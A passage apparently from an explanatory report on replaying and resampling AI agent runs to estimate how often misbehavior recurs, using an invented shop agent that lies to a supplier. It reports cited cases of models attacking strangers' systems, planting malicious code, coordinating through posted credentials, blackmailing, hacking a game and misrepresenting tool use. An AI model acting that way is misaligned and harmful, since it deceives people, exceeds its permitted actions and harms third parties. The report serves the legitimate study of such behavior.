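Every part of the environment that investigators don't hold fixed can change between the original run and the replay. In the shop, the main sources of drift might look like this:

| Source | What might happen | What investigators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and prices | A rival has cut its price, so a claim about a cheaper offer is now true | Serve pages saved on day 19 |
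| Other people and agents | The supplier has a new sales manager, who gives discounts readily | Simulate the old manager from earlier letters |
| Timing and concurrency | The agent finishes its email before 9:20, when the supplier's latest message reaches the inbox; in the original run it finished after | Advance the shop's clock as fast per step as in the original run |
| Rate limits | Fifty continuations share a search account that allows 100 searches an hour, so the slower ones get errors | Give each its own quota, or run them one after another |
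| Expired credentials | The login for the supplier's ordering site has lapsed, and the agent spends the day trying to get back in | Simulate the site, including the login |
| Irreversible effects | The supplier has already delivered the goods and considers the matter closed | Simulate the supplier as of day 19 |

Timing can decide which situation the agent ends up in. In the incident with the internal research model, the target machine had a 24-hour limit and shut down midway through the task. The model went looking for it and ended up attacking strangers' systems. If investigators restored an earlier checkpoint and the 24 hours started over, the agent might finish its task before the shutdown. They would then find a low rate of such attacks, but only for runs in which the target stays up.

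Agents that share a live environment can also affect one another. If continuations can find each other's traces, they are not independent samples, however carefully investigators restored the starting point. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four runs of the same evaluation attacked the same real company, and the model found user accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in AISI's tests deliberately posted its own GitHub credentials in public so that other agents running the same test could use them, and later left instructions for coordinating.

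A small difference early in a run can have a large effect. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared pairs of runs with the same task and model, where one run in each pair had a single wrong value of a valid type in its first tool call. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the rate rose by 44.7 percentage points. An agent has a reason to try again after an error message, but not after a plausible wrong answer.

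The same study suggests that reading transcripts is a poor way to catch this. A panel of language models that judged the same pairs put the increase at only 2.5 points. Gurram measured mistakes in calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks, so the figures don't apply to lying. But a replay with an outdated price list puts the agent in the same position, where it receives one wrong fact, sees no warning and bases later steps on it.

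### Randomness in model serving

Even with the same prompt and a perfectly restored environment, the model may return different text. This is intentional at temperatures above zero, but at zero the text should always be the same.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

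The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. Its arithmetic routines, called kernels, add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's score, which is enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

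Thinking Machines Lab then used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement.

Later work has reduced the slowdown from determinism. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that many fast kernels already give the same result at any batch size, and that outputs vary because of how the server chooses among them. When they fixed only the few values that drive this choice, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of the same serving programs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another system, LLM-42, which generates text in the usual way, verifies it, and rolls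 back where necessary. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need determinism.

People who run the model themselves can use these methods. Hydari and Iqbal note that on a managed service, fixing the random seed usually can't remove this variation. Regenerated text can still closely match the original. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which more than 98% of tokens matched when the sampling settings stayed fixed. But even a small mismatch rate makes an exact replay of a long run unlikely. If rounding changes one token in 10,000 on average, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing the same run twice. This variation also makes it hard to compare the speed of serving systems, because each system would run a different workload. *AgentReplay* (2026) solves this problem by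 replaying recorded trajectories token by token.

Replays don't have to reproduce the original text exactly to estimate a continuation rate. The rate is already an average over random draws, and the server's rounding adds another source of randomness. If the server's load varies during the replays much as it did during the original run, the rounding won't bias the average.

That condition can fail. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the rounding as a shift in the model's token probabilities, which may also affect results above temperature zero. If investigators run every continuation at night on a nearly idle server, or on different hardware, the probabilities may shift in the same direction each time. At temperature zero, rounding is the only source of variation in the model's output, so the 8-in-1,000 rate of "New York City" may reflect how busy the server was during the test. Removing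 the rounding noise at temperature zero doesn't help either, because fifty continuations in a fixed environment would then be identical.

### Why a changed environment can bias the rate

A changed environment is different because it can bias every continuation in the same direction. Suppose the shop's agent first asks for a discount politely. If the supplier refuses, the agent then lies in 60% of continuations, and if the supplier agrees, in 10%. The real supplier would have refused 80% of the time, so the true rate of lying is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. If the simulated supplier refuses only 30% of the time, the rate falls to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. Sampling 5,000 continuations instead of 50 would reduce the random error, but the estimate would still be close to 25%.

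Williams and colleagues measured how large such errors can be. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in ChatGPT, they predicted how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. To do this, they had GPT-5.4 write the next response in conversations between users and its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

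To find out why, they also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the mix of conversations now matched real use, any remaining gap had to come from chance or from how they rebuilt the environment and sampled the responses. That gap accounted for most of their largest errors. They calculate that with a perfect rebuild, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

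They suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from the live product's, and they have since fixed this. So a systematic difference in how the model runs can also bias a rate. Their result therefore doesn't show how much simulated tools distort an agent's behavior. Most of the errors were much smaller than 21-fold. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median of 1.5-fold across several releases.

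### How closely simulators match real tools and people

Tools are easier to imitate than people, because investigators can often compare a simulated tool with the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. Before each comparison, the researchers loaded the simulator with the real tool's inferred state before the interaction, so that different data couldn't cause a mismatch. Simulators built from observations of the real tools scored roughly three times as high on two measures of text similarity as simulators built from documentation alone. The documentation-based simulators returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. Agents decide what to try next partly from such codes, so a vague error can lead an agent to act differently.

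*EnvSimBench* (2026) scores models on how well they simulate an environment, checking each step against an answer that a program can compute. This works for a stock ledger, where 40 mugs minus 12 must leave 28, but no program can compute how a supplier would have responded to a bluff.

Williams and colleagues tested their simulated tools by showing a model pairs of run endings, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. Without the original run, the code, the database of past calls and the read-only access, the model picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 powered both the simulator and the judge, so the judge may miss flaws that a different model would notice. A realistic ending can also be wrong. A supplier's polite refusal and polite acceptance are equally believable, but in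 the shop the rate depends on which one the agent gets.

Simulated people have been too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 real people in the role of customer, keeping the tasks and the agent the same. The models behaved more uniformly and cooperatively, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less often when a conversation went badly. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds. A simulated supplier that behaved the same way would give the shop's agent less reason to bluff.

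*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that the simulated customer in a widely used benchmark can't decide against the purchase or request it came for, because its instructions fix that goal. A simulated supplier built this way would never break off the talks. That could raise the rate of lying, because the standoff would last longer and the agent couldn't lose the deal by bluffing. So investigators can't assume that a simulated counterpart always biases the count downward.

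Instructions such as "be stubborn" are not a reliable remedy. The same paper cites earlier work in which models behaved very differently when given identical instructions. One sign of overacting appeared in anywhere from none to 19.4% of cases, depending on the model. One model may play a firm supplier while another plays a caricature, and the agent might realize from the caricature that it is in a simulation.

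### Checking a replay against the log

The simplest check is to feed the logged actions into the rebuilt environment and compare its responses with the logged ones, which doesn't require running the agent's model. Shen and colleagues did this for the steps before the checkpoint, but investigators can continue past it, through the lie and up to day 30. The ledger should match exactly. A simulated supplier won't use the same words, so investigators compare its decisions instead: how often it refuses, how long it takes to reply and what price it settles on. Since the agent's actions are fixed, any mismatch comes from the environment.

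Sampling the agent again over an uneventful part of the run tests the model, the scaffold and the environment together. Investigators could fork the shop on day 5, when the agent was only restocking, and sample 30 continuations to day 8. The log shows that the agent sent 4 emails in that period. If all 30 continuations contain between 11 and 20 emails, something is wrong with the replay. Day 19 would be a poor choice for this check, because the investigators picked it for its unusual outcome. If continuations from day 19 differ from the log, the replay may be faulty, or the lie may have been a rare event.

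With many logged runs, investigators can compare rates instead of single outcomes. Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4's coding traffic with GPT-5.4 itself and simulated tools. OpenAI says the rates of misaligned behavior matched those in real use "just about, within error bars". This match is stronger evidence than fooling a judge, because it concerns the behavior the researchers wanted to measure.

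Investigators can also change the simulator and see whether the rate changes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) sets a related test for simulated customers: repeated runs with an unchanged agent should give nearly the same results. In the shop, two models could play the supplier. If the agent lies in 50% of continuations with one and 25% with the other, the investigators should report both figures, because the choice of supplier model affects the rate more than any error that extra sampling could reduce.

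A simulation can pass these checks and still be inaccurate, partly because a single log contains so little to compare it with. Suppose the log has ten supplier replies to discount requests, and eight are refusals. A simulated supplier that refuses 30% of the time would produce eight or more refusals in fewer than 2 out of 1,000 sets of ten replies, so the check would detect the mismatch. One that refuses 60% of the time would do so in 17% of sets, too often to rule it out. With the figures used earlier, that supplier would lower the measured rate of lying from 50% to 40%.

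Williams and colleagues warn that a flaw in the environment and a shift in the mix of conversations may push a rate in opposite directions, so a forecast can be accurate only because the two errors cancel out.

Checks can miss some of the distortions they are designed to find. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes two kinds of comparison: whether simulated conversations resemble real ones as a group, and whether each keeps the goals, limits and character of the user it imitates. The researchers then made simulated users give more favorable feedback to one chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three sets of tests they tried detected the favoritism.

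The supplier's reactions matter most and are the hardest part of the rebuilt shop to check. Days 5 to 8 can show that the shop handles restocking, but the rate of lying from day 19 to day 30 depends on how the supplier reacts when the agent bluffs and when it doesn't. The log contains only one bluff and one reply to it.

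## Choosing the point from which to resample

Once investigators have rebuilt the shop, they can restart it from any saved checkpoint, and the rate they find depends on which one they pick. Suppose they draw 100 continuations from each of four points and count those in which, by day 30, the agent tells a supplier about an offer that doesn't exist. The figures are again invented and differ from the earlier ones.

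| Restart from | Continuations with the false claim | What the count estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 2 of 100 | How often a fresh 30-day run contains the lie |
| Morning of day 19 | 5 of 100 | How often the agent lies after these particular 18 days |
| After the supplier refuses a discount | 31 of 100 | How often it lies once it has this refusal in its inbox |
| Just before the agent writes the email | 88 of 100 | How often it goes through with the lie after noting in its planning file that it should mention a cheaper rival |

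All four are sound estimates. A developer deciding whether to let the agent run shops needs the 2%, while one who wants to improve how it handles refusals needs the 31%. The 88% is useful for designing a monitor, because one that stopped the agent whenever such a note appeared in its planning file would prevent a lie about seven times out of eight in this situation. Reporting only that the lie recurred in 88% of replays would be accurate, but most readers would conclude that the agent lies very often.

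The rate rises by 3 percentage points over the first 18 days, which is small enough to be due to chance. It rises by 26 points between the morning of day 19 and the refusal, by 57 between the refusal and the email, and by the remaining 12 when the agent writes the lie.

The 26-point rise covers two events, the agent's request for a discount and the supplier's refusal. *TreeHCA* (2026), a paper on training agents, distinguishes the value of a history from the value of an action, which averages over the environment's possible responses. Investigators can separate the two events in the same way by forking right after the request and drawing a new supplier reply each time. Suppose the supplier refuses one request in six, and the agent lies in 31% of continuations after a refusal and 1% otherwise. The rate after the request would then be 1/6 × 31% + 5/6 × 1% = 6%, so the request raised it by 1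 point, from 5%, and the refusal raised it by another 25. If the supplier is simulated, this split depends on how often the simulation refuses.

### Why the rate climbs in a run that ends in the behavior

Write V_t for P(B | h_t), the continuation rate after step t. Averaged over everything that could happen next, the rate stays where it is:

E[V_{t+1} | h_t] = V_t

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. In the shop, the rate is 6% before the supplier replies and moves to 31% or 1% afterward, but the average of those two values, weighted by their probabilities, is still 6%. Bigelow and colleagues applied the same identity to tokens. They calculated the probability of each answer before a token by averaging its probability after each likely alternative, weighted by the model's probability of choosing that alternative.

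Investigators seldom replay an average run, though. They replay one that ended in a lie, and such runs pass more often through histories that make lying likely. By Bayes' rule, a possible next history is V_{t+1} / V_t times as common among the runs that end in the behavior. The refusal follows one request in six overall, but 86% of those that end in a lie. For runs selected this way, the expected rate after the next step is

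E[V_{t+1} | h_t, B] = V_t + Var(V_{t+1} | h_t) / V_t

A variance can't be negative, so the expected rate stays the same or goes up. In the example it goes from 6% to 27%.

Every run that ends in the lie starts at the scenario rate of 2% and finishes at 100%, so the curve has to rise by 98 points somewhere. The rise is therefore not evidence that the agent was escalating or that pressure was building. Shen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to failed runs, where the chance of success falls from the starting pass rate to zero. Because the drops must add up to that pass rate, they can assign each step a share of the loss, which is negative where the agent partly recovered.

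Investigators also need to replay honest runs to learn how the lying run differs from them. If the agent received the same refusal in another run and stayed honest, the rate there may also have jumped to around 31% before falling to zero. An honest run can even reach a rate of 88%, since one run in eight still ends without a lie from there. But at most 2.3% of fresh runs can reach 88%, because if more did, more than 2% would end in a lie.

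Investigators can also use the martingale property to check the replay. If they take fresh runs without looking at how the runs ended, fork each on the morning of day 19 and average the rates, the result should match the scenario rate within sampling error. Shen and colleagues ran a simpler check on five tasks by restarting the agent from an empty history. On all five, its success rate was consistent with that of the original runs.

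The property holds only if the definition of the behavior, the agent and the deadline stay the same. Giving every continuation a fresh 30 days would break it. Shen and colleagues restored the agent's full step limit at each checkpoint on ten runs. The step with the largest drop stayed within three steps of its previous position in only six runs and moved later in the other four, so part of what had looked like an effect of the agent's actions came from having fewer steps left.

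### Sudden jumps and slow drifts

Some outcomes do depend on a single point in the text. Bigelow and colleagues looked for such points in GPT-3.5's answers to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position they tried up to ten tokens and sampled 30 endings for each, which took around a million tokens per answer. They then used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the odds of different outcomes. They found at least one change in 63% of answers to a task about joining the last letters of names, but none in answers about coin flips. One arithmetic answer had two, both at an opening parenthesis.

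A jump may only mark where the model writes down its choice. On a physics question, the answer stayed uncertain until GPT-3.5 started writing the number itself, with a 54% chance of a 9 and a 29% chance of an 8. Similarly, the last 12 points in the shop show when the agent lied but reveal little about why.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled sentence by sentence. They chose ten math problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and drew 100 continuations at every sentence. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first headed for the wrong answer, 20. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13,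 where it began converting the number to decimal. Across the problems, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier conclusion mattered more than those in which it calculated.

The same researchers tried a shortcut, interrupting the model at each sentence and making it answer immediately. This missed the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the calculations that the sentence led to. For the same reason, asking the shop's agent on day 19 whether it plans to bluff is no substitute for letting it continue.

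Other influences build up without a sudden jump. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the start of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time and sampling 100 continuations after each. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The hint had skewed many small choices, so there was no single sentence where the reasoning went wrong.

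Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. Of their 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion.

In a two-week study of why models cheat at games, Gerson and Aditya found a clear turning point in one model but not in another. Their agents played tic-tac-toe on a large board against a strong opponent and could either give up points for a hint or hack the game. The researchers sampled 20 continuations from just before each action and 20 from just after. Sampling at these points works even on hosted models that can't resume a half-finished response. In one run, OpenAI's o3 became markedly more likely to hack after it tried to read the opponent's source code. The attempt failed and gave o3 no useful information, so it isn't clear whether the attempt itself or the reasoning behind it made the difference.

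The researchers found no such turning point with GPT-5. In one run, the actions with the largest effects were reading the game's file, starting a practice game and making an ordinary move. They warn that resampling a single run makes it hard to tell a real cause from an accident of rare samples. Twenty continuations on each side are also few enough that the difference between the two rates can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

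### Why a search for the decisive step can fail

One way to find a jump is to compare the rates at the start, middle and end of a run, keep the half with the larger change, and repeat. This works if the rate moves in only one direction, but it can miss a jump if the rate rises and then falls. For example, the rates at nine evenly spaced checkpoints in the shop might be 5, 5, 45, 45, 8, 8, 8, 88 and 88%. The rate rises to 45% when the supplier threatens to cancel a delivery, falls when another shipment arrives, and rises again after the refusal. The search first compares 5, 8 and 88%, so it keeps the second half and finds the refusal but misses the threat, which raised the rate by 40 points and might well produce lies in other runs.

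If the rate changes gradually, there may be no decisive step to find. When Shen and colleagues simulated their search on the curves they had measured, it found the step with the largest drop in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps of it in 47%. But in all 47 runs they found what they call the point of no return, the earliest step from which they could be confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%. In the shop, the equivalent would be the first checkpoint after which the lie is almost certain.

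Reading the log doesn't reliably identify the step either. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in each failed run, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. At about two thirds of the marked steps that they tested, the chance of success hadn't dropped at all. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, often when the agent read something and drew the wrong conclusion. In one run, a routine file search pointed the agent to the wrong part of the program, and the number of successful continuations fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32. Investigators who fork only where the log looks dramatic can easily miss such a step.

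Another mistake is to compare each restart with the original run instead of with the next checkpoint. Restarting the shop from day 1 avoids the lie 98 times out of 100, which makes the agent's first action look very important even if it only opened the stock ledger, because the restart also redraws everything that came later. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this by choosing the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than sampling error. In the shop, that step is the email itself, where 12 of 100 restarts avoid the lie. With only ten continuations, the effect might not exceed sampling error, and the rule would then pick an earlier step. Comparing neighboring checkpoints avoids that dependence on sample size.

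Two steps may also matter only in combination. Suppose the agent lies if the supplier refuses a discount on day 19 and the agent noted on day 12 that the supplier seemed nervous, but not otherwise. Each happens 30% of the time, independently of the other. The lie then occurs in 9% of runs when investigators leave both steps to chance, in 30% when they keep one as logged, and in 100% when they keep both. Keeping the note adds 21 percentage points if the refusal is left to chance, but 70 if the refusal is also kept.

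Shah averages each step's effect over the orders in which the steps can be held fixed, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Here it gives each step 45.5 points, half of the 91-point difference. In a synthetic test with this structure, Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points. The method is harder to apply to real runs, because the agent may not ask for a discount in a given continuation, and inserting the recorded refusal would then make no sense.

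### Resampling a step and editing it

Resampling a step shows how likely the agent was to act differently at that point, because the agent is free to repeat its original action or take another. To find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, investigators can edit the step instead, replacing it with an action, message or tool result they choose and sampling what follows.

Resampling a turn and forcing a correct action can give very different impressions of the same turn. *PivotOPD* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from mistakes, reports on 420 replayed failures. Unchanged replays succeeded 8.2% of the time. Resampling the turn where the agent first went wrong did no better, at 6.9%. Forcing a correct action at a later turn raised success to 17.2%, although with wide margins of error. If an agent makes the same mistake nearly every time, resampling that turn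 produces no jump, even if a better action would have helped a lot. For example, if the shop's agent responds to every refusal by looking for leverage, the step where it does so would look unimportant in a resampling study, yet it could be the best place to intervene.

The agent may ignore edits. Macar and colleagues tried to deter models from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. The sentences were all off-policy, meaning that a person, another model or the same model in a different context had written them. Most had little effect on the blackmail rate.

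The researchers then sampled many next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. These on-policy sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model carried on as if nothing had been inserted after 11.4% of the on-policy sentences, compared with 24.5% of the handwritten ones.

A model's output depends on the text in front of it, so an identical sentence would have the same effect whoever wrote it, and any difference between handwritten and on-policy edits must come from which sentences they supply. A handwritten "But I'm not sure" in the middle of a confident plan can be out of place, and the model may drop it or argue against it, whereas a doubt the model could plausibly have raised itself follows from the preceding text. So if a handwritten warning fails to stop the shop's agent from lying, the agent might still have stopped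 if it had come to doubt the plan on its own. On-policy edits are limited to what the agent might write, and they can require many samples. If the agent expresses doubt in one sample out of 200, investigators need about 200 samples to get one usable sentence.

Telling an agent about an event can also have a different effect from putting it through the event. Gerson and Aditya had o3 play a practice game before the real one. It hacked more often and asked for more hints after losing the practice game than after winning it. When they only told o3 that it had lost or won, the result made no significant difference. GPT-5 did respond to being told, but its use of hints changed less than when it had played. In the shop, a line about a stubborn supplier in the system prompt is therefore a poor stand-in for a history with two refusals.

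A single continuation after an alternative action proves little about that action's effect, whether the action was resampled or edited in. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file and then fixed a bug. In a fork, it read the documentation instead and failed. The paper cautions that one such pair doesn't establish how the choice of file affected the outcome, since the agent might also have failed in another continuation after reading the test file.

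### When a removed idea comes back

Suppose investigators restart the shop agent's run just before it writes the note about mentioning a cheaper rival. In some continuations the agent leaves the note out, but has the same idea an hour later and lies anyway. The rate of lying barely changes, so the investigators might wrongly conclude that the idea did not influence the lie.

Bogdan and colleagues partly address this problem by measuring a sentence's importance only against replacements with a clearly different meaning. This excludes continuations in which the model immediately restates the same thought, but it still includes those in which the thought returns later.

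After resampling a sentence, Macar and colleagues searched the rest of the new reasoning for the closest match. If it was similar enough, they resampled again from there, and they repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds, whereas important planning statements were harder to remove. All types of sentences had looked about equally important for blackmail on the simpler measure. The importance of planning became clear only when they limited the comparison to continuations in which the idea never returned.

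A drawback of that restriction is that it selects continuations by what happens later in them. If the removed sentence is a plan to send a threatening email, reasoning that never returns to that plan will seldom end in a threat, whatever initially led the model away from it. Part of the large effect of planning sentences could come from this selection. For the shop, investigators could report the rate for all continuations alongside the rate for those in which the idea did not return, with the number of continuations in each group.

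### Spending a fixed sampling budget

If investigators already know which situation they care about, such as the moment after a refusal, they should spend the whole budget on that checkpoint. They need a search only if they want to find out where the rate changes. With 1,000 continuations, they could divide them like this:

| Stage | Where | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse pass | 12 checkpoints across the run, 20 continuations each | 240 |
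| Finer pass | 10 new checkpoints around the largest changes, 20 each | 200 |
| Confirmation | Both ends of the chosen jump, 150 fresh continuations each | 300 |
| Rate to report | The start of the run | 260 |

Investigators should spread the coarse checkpoints evenly, but move a few to just before and just after outside events such as the supplier's replies. In the finer pass, they should follow large falls as well as large rises, and keep investigating at least two places so that they don't use all the samples on one big jump.

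Running 20 continuations per checkpoint in a first look avoids many of the false leads that smaller numbers produce. If the true rate is 30% at every checkpoint and each gets only eight continuations, the measured rate will still rise by 25 points or more between a given checkpoint and the next about 21% of the time. A search across a dozen checkpoints would usually find at least one such rise. With 20 continuations at each, the chance for a given pair of consecutive checkpoints falls to about 6%.

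The confirmation stage needs fresh samples because the largest of many noisy differences is probably an overestimate. Shen and colleagues had this problem when they added continuations around the largest drop from their first pass. The final estimate of the largest drop was based on at least 32 continuations at each end in only 13 of their 47 runs. In the others, the drop they were trying to confirm shrank so much that a different one, estimated from fewer samples, became the largest. They also pooled the new continuations with the old ones, which only partly corrects the overestimate. Investigators studying the shop should calculate the size of the jump from the 300 fresh continuations alone. If the jump disappears, they should report that, because searching until some jump survives would again favor overestimates.

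Skipping confirmation is a poor way to reduce the number of continuations. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, it cut the average from 276 to 147 per run, but the search then found the right step 16% of the time instead of 28%. Spacing the first checkpoints further apart cut the average to 230 with no loss of accuracy. Dividing the confirmation samples unequally barely improves precision. With true rates of 31% and 88%, the best split of 300 samples is 176 and 124, which lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.6 percentage points, with an equal split, to 4.5.

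Continuations also differ in length. One that starts on day 1 of the shop takes 600 steps, while one that starts just before the email takes at most 233, so investigators should plan their compute in steps or tokens. They can end a continuation as soon as the agent lies, because the outcome is then settled. Stopping early saves the most at late checkpoints, where the lie usually comes almost at once.

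Investigators with many logs can also draw a few samples from each. Macar and colleagues did this for hiring decisions, generating 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and resampling only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. One resample per sentence is far too few to show what happened in any one piece of reasoning, but the averages showed, for example, that remarks about a candidate being overqualified made the model more likely to reject them. A company with a hundred logs in which a supplier refused a discount could draw a few continuations before and after each refusal. This would show how much refusals raise the rate of lying in general, which 1,000 continuations of the day-19 run couldn't show.

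## Deciding whether a continuation shows the same behavior

The counts so far have treated every continuation as a clear yes or no, but many are harder to classify. The shop's agent might invent a cheaper offer and tell a different supplier about it, or it might falsely tell the original supplier that the owner has cut its budget. Before sampling, investigators need to decide whether such cases count, because the decision can more than double the estimated rate.

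### How broad to make the definition

Suppose they draw 200 continuations from the moment after the supplier refuses a discount and run them toward day 30. Three definitions might give these counts, invented like all the shop's figures:

| Definition | What counts | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The agent tells this supplier that a rival has offered the same goods for less, and no such offer exists | 52 (26%) |
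| Middle | The agent makes any false claim to any supplier | 84 (42%) |
| Broad | The agent deceives anyone for gain, customers included | 118 (59%) |

The earlier figure of 31% from this checkpoint covered a nonexistent offer made known to any supplier, so it falls between the first two.

Investigators who want to know whether the day-19 email was a fluke need the narrow definition. A developer deciding whether to let the agent negotiate needs the middle one, since a false claim about the budget deceives a supplier just as much. The rate under the broad definition may have little to do with the refusal. If the agent tells customers every week that a sale ends tonight, that rate will be high from almost any checkpoint.

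Investigators can write down all three in advance and report a count for each. They won't foresee every borderline case, so they can also draw a pilot batch of perhaps 20 continuations, use it to decide how to classify cases such as a vague "we have other options", and leave that batch out of the counts.

The estimated recurrence rate can depend heavily on how the behavior is defined, as in one of Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went on to upload its malicious package by the original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Counting those continuations as the same behavior raises the rate from zero to 22%, although some people would say that looking for a simulated target is what the model should have done.

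Investigators also have to choose whether to count actions or runs. The 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found occurred in 10 of its 122 runs, so there were 16 actions per 100 runs, but only 8% of runs contained at least one.

The narrow and middle definitions depend only on whether a claim is false. To call the claim a lie, investigators also need evidence that the agent knew it was false, which they may not have if the software had cleared the rivals' prices from the agent's prompt.

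### Outcomes that a yes or no hides

Under the narrow definition, 148 of the 200 continuations are a "no", for very different reasons:

| What the agent did | Continuations |
|---|---|
| Sent the false claim | 52 |
| Tried to send it, but the email failed | 6 |
| Planned it in its reasoning or notes, but never tried | 21 |
| Reached day 30 without planning or trying it | 93 |
| Ran out of steps before day 30 without planning or trying it | 28 |

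The rate is 29% if failed attempts count, and about 40% if plans count too. A failed attempt should usually count when the question is how the agent behaves, because only the mail server prevented the lie. A plan that the agent drops is weaker evidence, since the agent may have reconsidered.

Published rates often combine these outcomes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. They sorted 2,250 continuations from ten models into five categories, then merged these into a yes-or-no label. They report that models continued attacking in 42% of continuations. This rate includes harmful actions that a model completed, attempted or only prepared.

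In a second test with 100 simulated scenarios, the same researchers reported each stage of an attack separately. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 8%, so its "attack rate" could be either figure, depending on which stage counts as an attack.

Recording why the agent stopped also helps. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five models mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of scope. A model that stopped because of an obstacle might well attack where the obstacle is missing. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that runs often ended with the model repeatedly failing a simulated CAPTCHA, so they treat their 29% rate of attempted delivery as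 a lower bound.

Graders also need to read each continuation to the end. Järviniemi and colleagues saw models reason about harm, drop a plan to attack one target, and then attack the project's maintainer anyway. A grader who stopped reading when the model dropped the first plan would have marked those continuations as not showing the behavior.

### How long to let a continuation run

Because the rate depends on the time window, investigators should record the day of each false claim. Of the 52 in the shop, 30 might come on day 19, 11 more by day 21 and the last 11 by day 30, which gives cumulative rates of 15%, about 20% and 26%. The dates also help investigators tell whether a claim follows from the day-19 refusal or from a new refusal on day 27.

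The 28 continuations that ran out of steps leave the day-30 rate uncertain. If none of them would have contained the claim, the rate is 26%, and if all of them would have, it is 40%. Dropping them gives 52 out of 172, or 30%, but that is right only if the claim would have appeared in them as often as in the rest. It probably wouldn't have, because an agent that is still haggling uses more steps and has more chances to bluff. It is cleaner to count only up to a day that every continuation reached. If the first one to run out stopped on day 24, the rate up to day 24 has no unfinished cases.

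Some rubrics give unfinished runs a default verdict. One rubric in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, passes a run that runs out of turns. That may be reasonable for a test of competence, but in a replay that checks for lying, it would count an agent as honest even if it was about to lie.

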